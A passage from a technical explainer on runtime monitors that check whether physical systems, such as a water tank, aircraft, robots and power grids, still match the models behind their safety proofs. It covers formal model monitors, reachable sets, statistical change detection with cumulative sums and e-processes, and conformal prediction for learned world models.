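These figures assume perfect pumps. If the model allows the pumps to be off by 0.05 litre per second, the range of possible levels widens at both ends every second, and the leak never sets off the alarm. Missing the leak is reasonable because a proof for that model already accounts for that much extra water.

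At seconds 3 and 4 in the table, the true level lies outside the range in the last column because the rolling check computes that range from a model that is already wrong. The version of the theorem for rolling checks allows a controller to use this narrower range, and therefore less margin, but its proof assumes that the true level is inside the range. During a slow leak, this assumption is false for two seconds before the alarm. It seems wiser to use the narrower range only for raising alarms and to leave the controller its full margin.

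With that margin, a leak this slow is not dangerous in itself, because the controller reads the tank's level every second and makes room for the extra water. The alarm is useful because the leak may get worse. Drift is more serious when the proof treats a quantity as fixed. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of two aircraft avoiding each other, where the model holds the other aircraft's speed constant. In their illustration, the speed begins to change at step 6, but the pairwise check detects nothing until a larger jump at step 8.

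### How large the monitors become

Mitsch and Platzer built monitors for five systems. The table gives the results for models that include sensor error. The size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the formula. The prover first finds a formula that contains phrases such as "there is a true level", then removes them to leave arithmetic. The time includes checking the safety proof.

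| System | Size before removing "there is" | Final size | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 35 | 100 | 4 seconds |
| Two aircraft avoiding each other | 102 | 169 | under 30 seconds |
| Train control | 137 | 206 | 11 seconds |
| Road traffic control | 208 | 877 | just under 2 minutes |
| Robot avoiding collisions | 513 | 10,980 | 32 minutes |

The robot's model has only 15 variables, but its formula grew about twentyfold in the last step, and the software's attempt to shorten it timed out after two minutes. In the worst case, the time needed to remove "there is" from a formula grows doubly exponentially, so a model of a power grid would require splitting the problem into parts.

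Running the finished monitor is much easier. The time needed to evaluate a formula for given numbers is proportional to its size, and a modern processor can perform 10,980 operations very quickly.

Better proof methods also make monitors much smaller. The model monitor for road traffic control had 19,850 operators in 2016, while the 2018 version without sensor error had 197. The earlier method split the proof into many branches that repeated nearly the same conditions, whereas the later one rewrites the formula in place.

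Mitsch and Platzer also ran simulations with random sensor errors and recorded when the system had actually departed from its model. Of the steps that the tank monitor passed, 94% followed the model, and it passed 93% of all the steps that did. For the train, the figures were 100% and 98%. For the aircraft, they were 100% and 81%, but that test had only five runs of 15 steps. Even a monitor that has been proved to match the model can miss departures smaller than the sensor error.

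### Comparing readings with reachable sets

Althoff, Roehm and colleagues developed a different test. It computes the *reachable set*, which contains every output the model could produce at a given time, and checks whether the measurement lies inside. A model is *reachset-conformant* if the real system's outputs always lie inside the model's reachable set.

Exact reachable sets can be computed only in special cases, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out, so software computes slightly larger sets that contain them. A monitor using these larger sets can miss a departure from the model, but the enlargement cannot cause a false alarm.

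In the tank with its pumps off and a first reading of 3.0, every later reading should lie between 2.8 and 3.2. If the readings have no error, a leak of 0.05 litre per second pushes them below this range at step 5, just as in the rolling check. But the sequence 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 passes, even though no constant level could produce both 3.2 and 2.8. The check misses this because the reachable set records what is possible at each moment, but not which values are possible together.

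*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares this with two stricter relations. *Trace conformance* requires the model to reproduce each whole sequence of outputs, so it rules out the sequence above. *Simulation conformance* also requires the model to reproduce the internal states, so someone has to measure them.

The property being certified determines how strict the relation must be. Reachset conformance is enough for "the level never exceeds 10", because it ensures that the real tank cannot reach a level the model cannot reach. A property about the order of events, such as "after any reading above 9, the level falls within five seconds", generally needs trace conformance.

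The same paper shows how to choose the tolerances, which so far have been given as 0.1 litre. The software starts with an ordinary model and some recorded runs, then looks for error bounds just wide enough for the model to explain every recording while keeping the reachable sets small. For all three relations, this is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Lützow and colleagues also derive a limit on how often a new run will fall outside the resulting model. They tested the method on two simulated systems and on measurements from an industrial robot. The resulting models covered new behaviour more reliably than those from two simpler methods, and their reachable sets were similar in size or smaller.

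The limit applies to new runs under the same conditions as the recorded ones. This is useful for a monitor because the tolerances will not allow for a hose left running if nobody left one running during the recordings. However, a fault already present during the recordings counts as normal behaviour.

Speed is the main objection to using reachable sets at run time. Mitsch and Platzer argue that computing them during operation is demanding and takes an unpredictable amount of time, whereas their method does the heavy computation beforehand. Lützow and colleagues report recent research showing that reachset-conformant models of separate parts can combine into a conformant model of the whole. This might make large systems manageable, since engineers could model a grid one substation at a time.

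### From a proved formula to a running program

A correct formula can still give wrong results on a computer, because computers round numbers and compilers contain bugs. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs from the model down to the machine code.

The software handles rounding by storing each quantity as a pair of whole numbers, one no larger than the true value and one no smaller. A comparison such as x < 10 counts as true only if it holds for every value between them. If the interval straddles 10, the result is "unknown", and the monitor treats this as a failure. Rounding can therefore cause a false alarm but cannot hide a violation. A compiler that has been proved correct then produces the machine code.

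The final theorem is that as long as the program reports no violation, the physical system is in a safe state. This depends on several things that the proofs do not cover:

- The sensors and the software that reads them have to work as specified.
- The AI controller must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory.
- The core code of two proof checkers, about 12,000 lines, has to be correct, along with a small hand-written parser and the software that solves arithmetic problems.

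Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at up to 25 centimetres per second. One of the controllers was deliberately faulty and jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped before reaching an obstacle that moved towards it. In simulations, the model monitor tolerated small disturbances and detected both large ones and obstacles that moved so as to cause a collision.

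The main weakness was the laser sensor, which could be off by 3 centimetres and detected only about 94% of obstacles, although the proofs treat its readings as exact. The team's safety margin of about 3 centimetres allowed for inaccurate distance readings and motor errors, but not for obstacles that the sensor missed.

Other tools produce reliable monitor code without starting from a physical model. In *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020) translate rules that engineers write by hand into monitor code. One such rule raises an alarm when a drone's altitude is below 200 for three readings in a row. For every rule set they tried, the tool either proved the code correct or found a mistake in the rules. The proof shows that the code follows the rules, but doesn't show whether they are the right rules.

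Amorim et al. (2026), in *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, generate small C programs that sit between a drone and its ground station and pass on only messages that follow the agreed protocol. Their total delay is a quarter of an earlier tool's. The drone can still drift off course in the wind while every message follows the protocol, so these monitors complement a model monitor but cannot replace one.

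### How much to loosen the check

The robot's monitor does not require the distance d to the obstacle to shrink exactly as the model predicts. With v for the speed, t for the time since the last decision and ε for the longest time allowed between decisions, it requires only

d ≥ v(ε − t)

The condition requires enough room to keep driving at the present speed until the next decision is due. The safety proof needs only this, and Bohrer and colleagues chose the looser condition because real sensor readings would constantly violate an exact one.

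This condition gives a later warning. The robot's cycles typically last between 0.18 seconds and the maximum of 0.22. At 25 centimetres per second, a check after 0.18 seconds requires a distance of only 1 centimetre, and a check after 0.22 seconds requires none. An obstacle that rushes towards the robot from half a metre away violates the model at once, but the condition fails only when the two are almost touching. This makes the monitor nearly the same as a property monitor.

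*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a similar retreat to a weaker check. The researchers used a *shield*, a program that overrides unsafe choices by a neural network driving a simulated car. The shield was supposed to act only while a model monitor confirmed that the car was behaving as modelled. In early experiments, the simulator differed so much from the model that a strict monitor would have disabled the shield in most situations. The researchers therefore had the monitor check only that the car was still in the region described by the proof's invariant.

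Mitsch and Platzer considered that check in 2016 and rejected it as a substitute for a model monitor. Once the invariant fails, the proof no longer guarantees that the controller can keep the system safe, and while the invariant holds, it gives no evidence that the system follows the model. The tank's invariant is "level at most 10", so an alarm based on it would sound only after water had spilled. If the monitor is being loosened because of sensor noise, the rolling check is a better compromise, since it tolerates the noise and still catches a slow leak within seconds. It would not have helped with the car, whose model was wrong in most situations and needed correcting first.

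## Checking observations against a model of how likely things are

The example so far has assumed that the tank's sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1 litre. Few real sensors have such a sharp limit. Most of their errors are small and a few are large, so engineers usually describe them with a probability distribution. A model like this rules out almost nothing. If the error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.05 litre, an error of 0.3 litre or more can happen, though only about once in 500 million readings.

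When the model gives only probabilities, the monitor has to judge whether the readings are too improbable for the model to be credible. It will sometimes be wrong, because improbable readings occasionally occur even when the model is correct. The certificate is also weaker, because it can only limit the probability of an overflow, not rule one out.

### Predicting the next reading

In this example, the tank has two sources of randomness. Each second, the pumps deliver slightly more or less than the controller commanded, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 litre. Each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 litre.

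The true level is hidden, so the monitor has to estimate it. The standard tool is the *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It repeats three steps every second:

1. Add the commanded flow to the last estimate, which gives a prediction.
2. Subtract the prediction from the new reading, which gives the residual.
3. Move the estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the reading.

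In step 3, the estimate moves by a fraction of the residual that depends on how noisy the sensor is compared with the pumps. With these numbers, the fraction settles at 0.18. Suppose the estimate is 5.00 litres, the controller adds 0.5 and the sensor then reads 5.61. The prediction was 5.50, so the residual is 0.11 and the new estimate is 5.50 + 0.18 × 0.11, or about 5.52.

Whether 0.11 litre is a lot depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading were. From that uncertainty, the filter calculates that the residual should have a standard deviation of 0.055 litre. Dividing the residual by this standard deviation gives the *normalised residual*, which is 2.0. A correct model produces a value at least this far from zero about once every 22 seconds, so this one does not justify an alarm. A hose adding 0.5 litre per second would produce a value of about 9 in its first second, which a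 correct model would almost never produce.

While the model holds, the normalised residuals are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Many statistical tests rely on this. The *chi-squared test* adds up the squares of several normalised residuals. For ten residuals, the sum averages 10 and exceeds 29.6 only once in a thousand times. If the sensor becomes twice as noisy as the model assumes, the sum averages about 40 and the test soon detects the change.

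The test detects slow leaks poorly. If a hose adds 0.005 litre per second, the filter keeps correcting its estimate upwards, but the estimate stays slightly too low. After a few seconds the normalised residuals average 0.5 instead of 0, which raises the average sum of ten squares only from 10 to 12.5. Squaring also removes the residuals' signs, and the best clue to a leak is that they are positive more often than negative.

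### Finding bad meters in a power grid

Power companies have used residuals in this way for about half a century. To run a grid safely, a control centre needs to know the voltage and its phase at every substation. Its meters measure only some of these values, and with errors. In 1970, Fred Schweppe and colleagues showed how to estimate the voltages and phases from all the meter readings together, using the physical laws that connect voltages to power flows.

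The method chooses the state x of the grid that makes this sum as small as possible:

J = Σ ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

Here zᵢ is the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) is what the meter should read if the state is x, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the meter's error. With m meters and n unknowns, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom (approximately, if the equations are non-linear) when the network model is right and no meter is faulty. A J too large for this distribution therefore signals *bad data*.

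For example, three meters on one power line might read 100, 101 and 110 megawatts, each with an error standard deviation of 1 megawatt. The best estimate is the average, 103.7, which gives J = 60.7. With two degrees of freedom, J should exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time, so something is wrong. The third meter has by far the largest normalised residual, at 7.8. The software removes its reading and repeats the calculation, and the other two agree well. With only two meters, the test could detect the disagreement but not identify the faulty meter, and with one meter there would be no residual to test.

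Control centres still use this chi-squared test and remove the worst reading. Many repeat the estimate at least every few minutes. Each run normally uses meter readings from a single moment, so it tests the network model and the meters but not a prediction of how the grid changes over time.

The model can be wrong even when every meter works. On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the official investigation, the estimator at MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the American Midwest, had produced unacceptably large residuals shortly after noon that day because its model treated an out-of-service power line as working. To look for the problem, an analyst stopped the estimator from running automatically every five minutes. The analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. By the time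 someone noticed, at about 14:40, a second line had failed and the model had not been updated to show it. The estimator was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

### Adding up small departures

The leak of 0.005 litre per second allows a direct comparison between tests. The monitor gets one normalised residual per second, and the leak shifts the average residual by half a standard deviation.

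The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a residual is more than three standard deviations from zero. If the model is correct, each residual has a 0.0027 probability of triggering an alarm, which produces about 233 false alarms a day. The leak raises the probability to 0.0064. The test then takes about 155 seconds on average to detect the leak, by which time the hose has added about 0.8 litre.

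In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total, the *cumulative sum*:

C⁺ = max(0, C + z − 0.25)

C is the old total, C⁺ is the new total, and z is the latest normalised residual. The subtracted amount is half the shift the designer wants to detect. While the model holds, z averages 0, so the total tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. The leak makes z average 0.5, so the total climbs by about 0.25 a second until it reaches the alarm threshold. A second total, using −z, detects water loss.

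The next table shows how long each test takes on average to detect the leak when the thresholds give equal false alarm rates. The figures for the cumulative sums come from a standard approximation.

| False alarms | One residual at a time | Two cumulative sums |
|---|---|---|
| 233 a day | 155 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 1 a day | 5.4 hours | 72 seconds |
| 1 a year | 7 weeks | 2 minutes |

When false alarms have to be rare, the cumulative sums detect a small leak much sooner than a test that checks one residual at a time. The single-residual test can reduce false alarms only by waiting for a more extreme residual, which a small leak hardly ever produces. The delay of the cumulative sums grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so for this leak, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 18 seconds to the delay.

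Under certain conditions, no other test achieves a better trade-off between detection delay and false alarms than Page's test. In 1971, Gary Lorden asked which test has the shortest average delay in the worst case, given a minimum average time between false alarms. The worst case covers both when the change happens and the readings just before it. Lorden proved that Page's test approaches the optimum as false alarms become rarer, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the test is exactly optimal at every false alarm rate.

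Both results hold for independent observations whose distributions before and after the change are known. A designer rarely knows how fast a future leak will be. A test tuned to a shift of half a standard deviation still catches larger shifts, but more slowly than a test tuned to them. If the residuals jump by three standard deviations, the simple test needs about 2 seconds at 233 false alarms a day, while the cumulative sums need 3 or 4 seconds, so it makes sense to run both.

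### Betting against the model

Page's test will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. For some monitors, such as one whose alarm shuts down a factory, the designer may want to limit the probability that the monitor *ever* raises a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary significance test does not achieve this. Even if the test uses the average of all residuals so far and raises an alarm only when that average is more than three standard errors from zero, a correct model will eventually fail it.

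A better approach treats the test as a bet against the model. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) explains the idea and applies it to the residuals of physical models. A bettor starts with one unit of money and places bets whose terms would be fair or unfavorable to the bettor if the model were true. If the model is true, no strategy can make money on average, so sustained gains are evidence that the model is false.

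For the tank, start with £1 and multiply it every second by

exp(0.5z − 0.125)

This multiplier is a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the residual z is if the average has shifted by 0.5 than if it has not. A residual of 1 turns £1 into £1.45, and a residual of −1 turns it into 54p. If the model holds, the multiplier averages exactly 1. Statisticians call a running total of money an *e-process* if its expected value under the model never exceeds £1, whatever rule decides when to stop.

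The alarm sounds when the money reaches £1,000. Let p be the chance that this ever happens if the model is correct. A gambler who stops on reaching £1,000 then has an average of at least 1,000p pounds. Since the average cannot exceed £1, p is at most 0.001. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which limits the probability of ever reaching 1/α to α. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies it to checking models during operation and notes that the limit holds no matter when or why the monitoring stops.

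*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that the actual probability of a false alarm may be well below this limit. For the tank, it is about 0.00075, because the money usually overshoots £1,000 rather than hitting it exactly.

Once the leak has shifted the residuals, the natural logarithm of the money grows by 0.125 a second on average, so it takes about 55 seconds to reach ln(1,000), or 6.9. This is almost three times as fast as the three-sigma test, although the total probability of a false alarm over unlimited time is only 0.001.

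That is also close to the theoretical limit. Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, gives a lower bound on the average number of samples that any test needs if it always detects the departure in the end:

ln(1/α) / D

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how fast evidence accumulates for the new distribution over the old one. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normal residuals, D is δ²/2, so a leak half as fast takes four times as long to detect. For a shift of 0.5, D is 0.125 and the bound is 55.3. The actual test takes two or three seconds longer, again because of the jump past the threshold.

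However, the 55-second figure applies only if the leak is present when the betting starts. While the model is right, the bettor steadily loses money. After an hour without a leak, the logarithm of the bettor's money is about −450, and if a leak started then, the bettor would need another hour just to win back the losses. Page's test avoids this by never letting the logarithm fall below zero.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo's *E-detectors* (2022) extends this approach to bets. The monitor starts a new bet every second and either adds up the winnings from all the bets or follows the most successful one. Saha and Ramdas's *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee. If the model is correct and the alarm threshold is A, the first false alarm comes after at least A seconds on average, and the chance of one within the first m seconds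 is at most m/A.

We can also keep the lifetime limit, but the £1 has to fund every future bet, so later bets get smaller and smaller stakes. With the stakes that Saha and Ramdas recommend, a leak that starts after one day takes about 190 seconds to detect, and one that starts after a year takes about 245. For a tank that runs for years, a limit on the false alarm *rate* seems more sensible. Page's test with one false alarm a year detects the leak in only 2 minutes. A lifetime limit suits a single flight or surgical operation better, because the betting starts near the beginning and has little time to lose money.

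All these numbers depend on the residuals being normal, but real errors often include more extreme values. If the residuals instead follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the three-sigma test produces about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 233. The bet also loses its guarantee, because its multiplier no longer has a finite average.

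Other bets need weaker assumptions. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1 and the model fixes its average at θ, one can multiply the money by

1 + λ(X − θ)

where X is the latest observation and λ is the size of the bet, chosen in advance and small enough to keep the money from going negative. This averages 1 for *any* distribution with that mean. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey, describes such methods as the first, to the knowledge of the surveyors, to offer proven false alarm rates for many problems where nobody knows the shape of the distribution. (Conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from recorded data, is another way to avoid assuming a shape.)

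### When the state is hidden and only part of the model is random

The Kalman filter requires a probability for everything, but nobody can give a defensible probability for some things that matter, such as whether a driver will decide to cross a runway.

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous plane about to land while a maintenance vehicle drives nearby. The driver's choices are nondeterministic, while the outcome of each choice and the errors of the camera system that locates the vehicle are random. A model that combines choices and chance in this way is a *Markov decision process*. Each state has a risk, such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps.

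The monitor receives a sequence of camera readings but can't observe the state directly. If the driver follows a fixed rule for making every choice, the readings determine a probability for each state. The risk under that rule is the average of the states' risks, weighted by these probabilities. The monitor has to calculate the highest such risk over all possible rules and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

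An obvious method is to update an estimate of the system's state after each reading. For a model without probabilities, the estimate is a set of possible states, as in the tank's rolling check. For a purely random model, it is one probability distribution, as in the Kalman filter. For a model that combines random behaviour with choices that have no assigned probabilities, it is a set of distributions, and their number can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states in which the monitor must track 2ⁿ distributions, so a model with 41 states can require more than a million.

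Ignoring unlikely states does not solve the problem. In one example, the monitor drops a state with a probability of one quarter. The next reading is possible only from that state, so the monitor wrongly treats the reading as impossible. Such shortcuts can cause unbounded error in the estimated risk.

Their alternative avoids updating and starts again from the whole sequence of readings:

1. Make one copy of the model's states for each reading so far, so that every path moves from one copy to the next.
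2. After the last reading, add two final states, "bad" and "good". A state with risk r leads to "bad" with probability r and to "good" otherwise.
3. Wherever a path contradicts a reading, send it back to the start.
4. Calculate the highest probability of reaching "bad" that any sequence of choices can achieve.

Step 3 has the same effect as repeatedly simulating the model and discarding every run that does not match the readings. Step 4 is a linear program, so the time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of readings. However, memory use grows with every reading, which is awkward for a system that runs for months.

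Junges and colleagues tested both methods on simulated systems, with 50 sequences of readings for each. A laptop had one second to calculate the risk after each reading. The table shows how many of the 50 sequences each method completed within this limit. "Updating" is a version that removes redundant distributions, and "unrolling" is the alternative with an exact solver.

| System | States | Updating, 100 readings | Unrolling, 100 readings | Unrolling, 500 readings |
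|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane landing, simple camera model | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Plane landing, camera that changes between two modes | 41,820 | 0 | 50 | 11 |
| Robot that must recharge, two-mode sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Robot avoiding another whose intention is hidden | 377,101 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| Robot avoiding another that is often out of view | 2,161 | 1 | 50 | 49 |

The difficulty of updating depends on how many states remain possible after the readings. The smallest model was the second-hardest to update, while the largest caused no trouble. A faster, approximate solver completed all 50 of the long sequences for the two-mode camera, but only 35 for the robot with the limited view, because improbable readings cause it numerical difficulties. Someone building such a monitor would have to try the methods on their own system.

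This monitor calculates the danger on the assumption that the model is correct. It can detect a false model only if the readings are impossible under every choice the driver could make. Detecting readings that are possible but implausible requires testing the model itself, and each way the driver could make the choices gives a different probability model to test.

### Rejecting every model in a set

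The ARIA programme needs tests like this. Dalrymple wants world models to combine Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, with Knightian uncertainty, which does not. Ammann retains both in the revised thesis. Such a world model is a set of probability models, with no indication of which one is right or how likely each is. A certificate must hold for every model in the set, so the monitor should raise an alarm only when the readings are implausible under all of them.

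Suppose the tank's pumps may consistently run a little fast or slow. This shifts the average normalised residual by some unknown amount between −0.25 and 0.25. A leak then shifts it to 0.5. To test the whole range at once, bet on 0.5 against the nearest permitted value, 0.25, by multiplying the money each second by

exp(0.25z − 0.094)

The multiplier averages 1 (before rounding) if the true average is 0.25, and less than 1 if the true average is lower. So the money cannot grow on average under any model in the set, and the false alarm limit holds for all of them. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) states the general rule that if a bet is no better than fair at each step under every model, the same limit holds for all of them.

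The wider model makes detection slower because the evidence now has to distinguish 0.5 from 0.25 instead of from 0. D falls from 0.125 to 0.031, and the average delay rises from 55 seconds to about 221. A leak that shifts the average by only 0.2 will usually never set off the alarm, but the certificate already covers it.

For a larger set, there may be no single nearest model known in advance. Shekhar describes a test for observations with a finite number of possible values. The money at any moment is a ratio. The numerator is the probability that a general-purpose forecasting method, which learns as it goes, gave to the observations so far. The denominator is the highest probability that any model in the set gives them. If the set contains the true model, that model's probability cannot exceed the denominator, so the ratio is never larger than the payoff of a fair bet against the truth.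 Shekhar proves that for independent observations and a closed, convex set, this test approaches the lower bound on delay as α shrinks.

The same ratio could turn the plane's Markov decision process into a model monitor, although Junges and colleagues do not attempt this. The monitor can compute the highest probability of the readings over all the driver's choices in polynomial time by working backwards from the last reading to the first. The false alarm limit would hold, but Shekhar's result about speed would not carry over directly, because successive camera readings are not independent. If the driver's possible choices can explain almost any sequence of readings, the money will hardly grow and the monitor will detect very little.

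With a set of models, it also matters whether the unknown quantity stays fixed or may vary within its range. The bet for the tank allows for both, because it is no better than fair at every step, whatever the pumps did before. In Saha and Ramdas's main setting, by contrast, the observations follow one unknown distribution from a set, and the monitor should raise an alarm if they switch to another, even one in the same set.

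Saha and Ramdas run bets against every candidate distribution from every possible starting time. They add up the winnings for each candidate and sound the alarm only when the *smallest* total reaches the threshold. Suppose the pumps' bias changes from −0.2 to 0.2. The readings before the change are evidence against 0.2 and those after it are evidence against −0.2, so eventually no constant bias can explain both. They prove that the delay is close to the theoretical minimum, provided the change comes late enough for the early readings to have ruled out the alternatives. A leak that has been there from the start looks like normal operation. The exact versions also get slower as they run. After a day of readings once a second, there are 86,400 bets to update for each candidate.

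If the certificate's proof assumes a constant bias, a change from −0.2 to 0.2 violates that assumption, and the monitor should raise an alarm. If the proof allows the bias to vary, that alarm would be false.

*Quickest Detection with Rough Path Signatures* (2026) also uses sets of models for the departures. It looks for the stopping rule that does best against the worst pair of models, one for before the change and one for after. This protects against the faults that are hardest to notice, but it requires a probability distribution for when the change will happen, which is hard to justify for a hose.

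*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk by replacing each probability in a model with an interval and reporting the highest risk that any model within the intervals gives. Widening the intervals therefore makes a risk monitor raise more alarms, but it makes a model monitor, which checks whether observations fit the model, raise fewer. An engineer who widens a model to stop nuisance alarms from the model monitor should check whether the risk monitor now raises too many.

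In one simulation, where a robot has to avoid another, a monitor that used single estimated probabilities understated the risk for almost half of the sequences. A monitor that used intervals almost always overstated it, which is the safer error, but took about 20 milliseconds per sequence, compared with 1.8 for the first monitor. On a large version of the plane-landing problem, all the monitors tested were far from the correct risk, and an even larger version did not finish within 12 hours. The interval monitor is guaranteed never to understate the risk only if the true model lies within the intervals, so a system that relies on this guarantee would still need a test that can reject the whole set of models.

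A set of models can also come from a statement in a certificate. Suppose the proof relies on the sensor failing to deliver a reading in at most 1% of seconds, whatever happened before. All the models that satisfy this condition form a set, and one bet tests them all. The bet multiplies the money by 5 when a reading goes missing and by about 0.96 when one arrives. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the money reaches £1,000 after about 167 seconds on average. This check takes little computation, but it only works for events that are harmless in themselves, because about eight readings go missing before the alarm.

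*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) reverses the hypothesis. The bet is against the claim that an event has a probability of *at least* α at every step, so a win supports a certificate instead of undermining it. For the tank's sensor, someone betting against the claim that readings go missing in at least 1% of seconds would reach £1,000 after 687 seconds without a missing reading. A monitor that ran both bets could report that the assumption had failed, that the evidence supported it, or that it was too early to tell.

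## Monitoring with learned world models

Someone who understood pumps wrote the tank's equations, but nobody can write equations like that for camera images of a robot handling a cable. Engineers instead train a neural network on recordings to predict what the sensors will show, given recent observations and the controller's next action.

One could train a network for the tank in the same way, using a month of recorded readings and flows. It would probably learn that the level rises by the commanded flow. But its errors would have no proven limit, and its forecasts could be far off for a combination of level and flow that never occurred during that month. The network may give no indication that such a forecast is unreliable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are prone to being "confidently incorrect" in novel situations, which are the situations a monitor is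 meant for.

Such a network is only at level 1 on their scale of world models, where level 0 means having no explicit model. Level 2 is a learned system that generates causal models. People can test such a system by checking whether it assigns enough credence to models scientists have already proposed. A program written by a language model can be at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

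If an AI writes the tank's two equations, an engineer can read them, a verifier can use them in a proof, and the monitors for hand-written models work unchanged. However, the figure of 0.1 litre for sensor error may be a guess, even though it looks like a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties with such programs.

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that better prediction does not close this gap, because uncertainty bounds and operating assumptions often remain outside a learned model. A network may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer cannot infer from this how safe a car will be when its own sensors degrade. The limit on the network's errors has to come from another source, usually more recordings.

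### Setting a tolerance by ranking past errors

*Conformal prediction* turns recorded errors into a tolerance. It has four steps:

1. Set aside some recordings that the network did not train on. These are the calibration data.
2. Run the network on them and note the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. With k errors and an allowed failure probability δ, use the error with rank (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the tolerance.

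For 999 errors and 99% coverage, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the tolerance is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 0.14 litre, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a forecast differs from the reading by more than 0.14 litre.

If conditions have not changed, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when ranked with the other 999, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. Ties can only raise this chance. This reasoning does not depend on how the network works or how the errors are distributed, but a poor network gets a wide tolerance.

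The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. For 95% of sets of 999 errors, the true false alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Even at 1%, a monitor that checks every second would raise 864 false alarms a day. Researchers therefore often give each run a single score, its largest error, but 99% coverage then requires at least 99 calibration runs.

The argument about ranks requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. Errors from successive readings usually aren't, because a sensor that reads high now will probably still read high a second later. Errors from separate runs come closer to being exchangeable. Turning on a hose breaks the assumption altogether, because the new errors come from a different distribution and may all be larger than the old ones.

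The tolerance is therefore a useful test of whether anything has changed. While nothing has, false alarms stay within the chosen rate. A monitor can also combine many ranks into a bet, as with e-processes. But the tolerance does not limit the network's errors after a change. If an engineer used 0.14 litre in the safety proof as the largest possible error, the proof would fail when the hose starts.

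### Forecasting a violation

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use these tolerances in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* to predict whether a system will break a safety requirement. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing behaviour over time. STL also gives each run a safety margin. If an aircraft must stay above 750 metres, the margin is its lowest altitude minus 750.

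One property monitor looks ahead by using a neural network to forecast the rest of the run. The researchers calculate the margin by which the forecast meets the requirement. On the calibration runs, they record how much the forecast overstated the true margin, then rank these errors to get a tolerance. In operation, the forecast margin must be larger than the tolerance before the monitor reports that the requirement will hold.

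One test used a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring to avoid the ground. The network trained on 1,520 runs and forecast the altitude for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and a target of 95%, the error was within the tolerance in 96 of 100 test runs. Another test used a simulated self-driving car rounding a long bend. With 200 calibration runs, the error was within the tolerance in 95 of 100 test runs for each of two controllers.

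A second version sets a separate tolerance for the altitude at each future moment, which helps show when and why the requirement might fail. It needs far more data, because sharing the 5% among 200 moments leaves 0.025% for each, and the rank formula then requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The driving simulator runs in real time, and Lindemann and colleagues did not try this version on the car.

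Both versions assume that conditions in operation match those during calibration. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, allow a limited change. One way to measure the change is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, their method amounts to using the error with rank

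(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)

rounded up. For the tank's 999 errors and 99% coverage, ε = 0.005 moves the tolerance from the 990th smallest error to the 995th. With ε = 0.01 the formula asks for the 1,000th of 999 errors, so no finite tolerance works. More data would not help, because this happens whenever ε reaches δ.

In their aircraft example, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to one recorded flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. They estimated ε at 0.142. With 2,000 calibration runs and a target of 80%, the ordinary tolerance fell short of the target and the wider one reached it.

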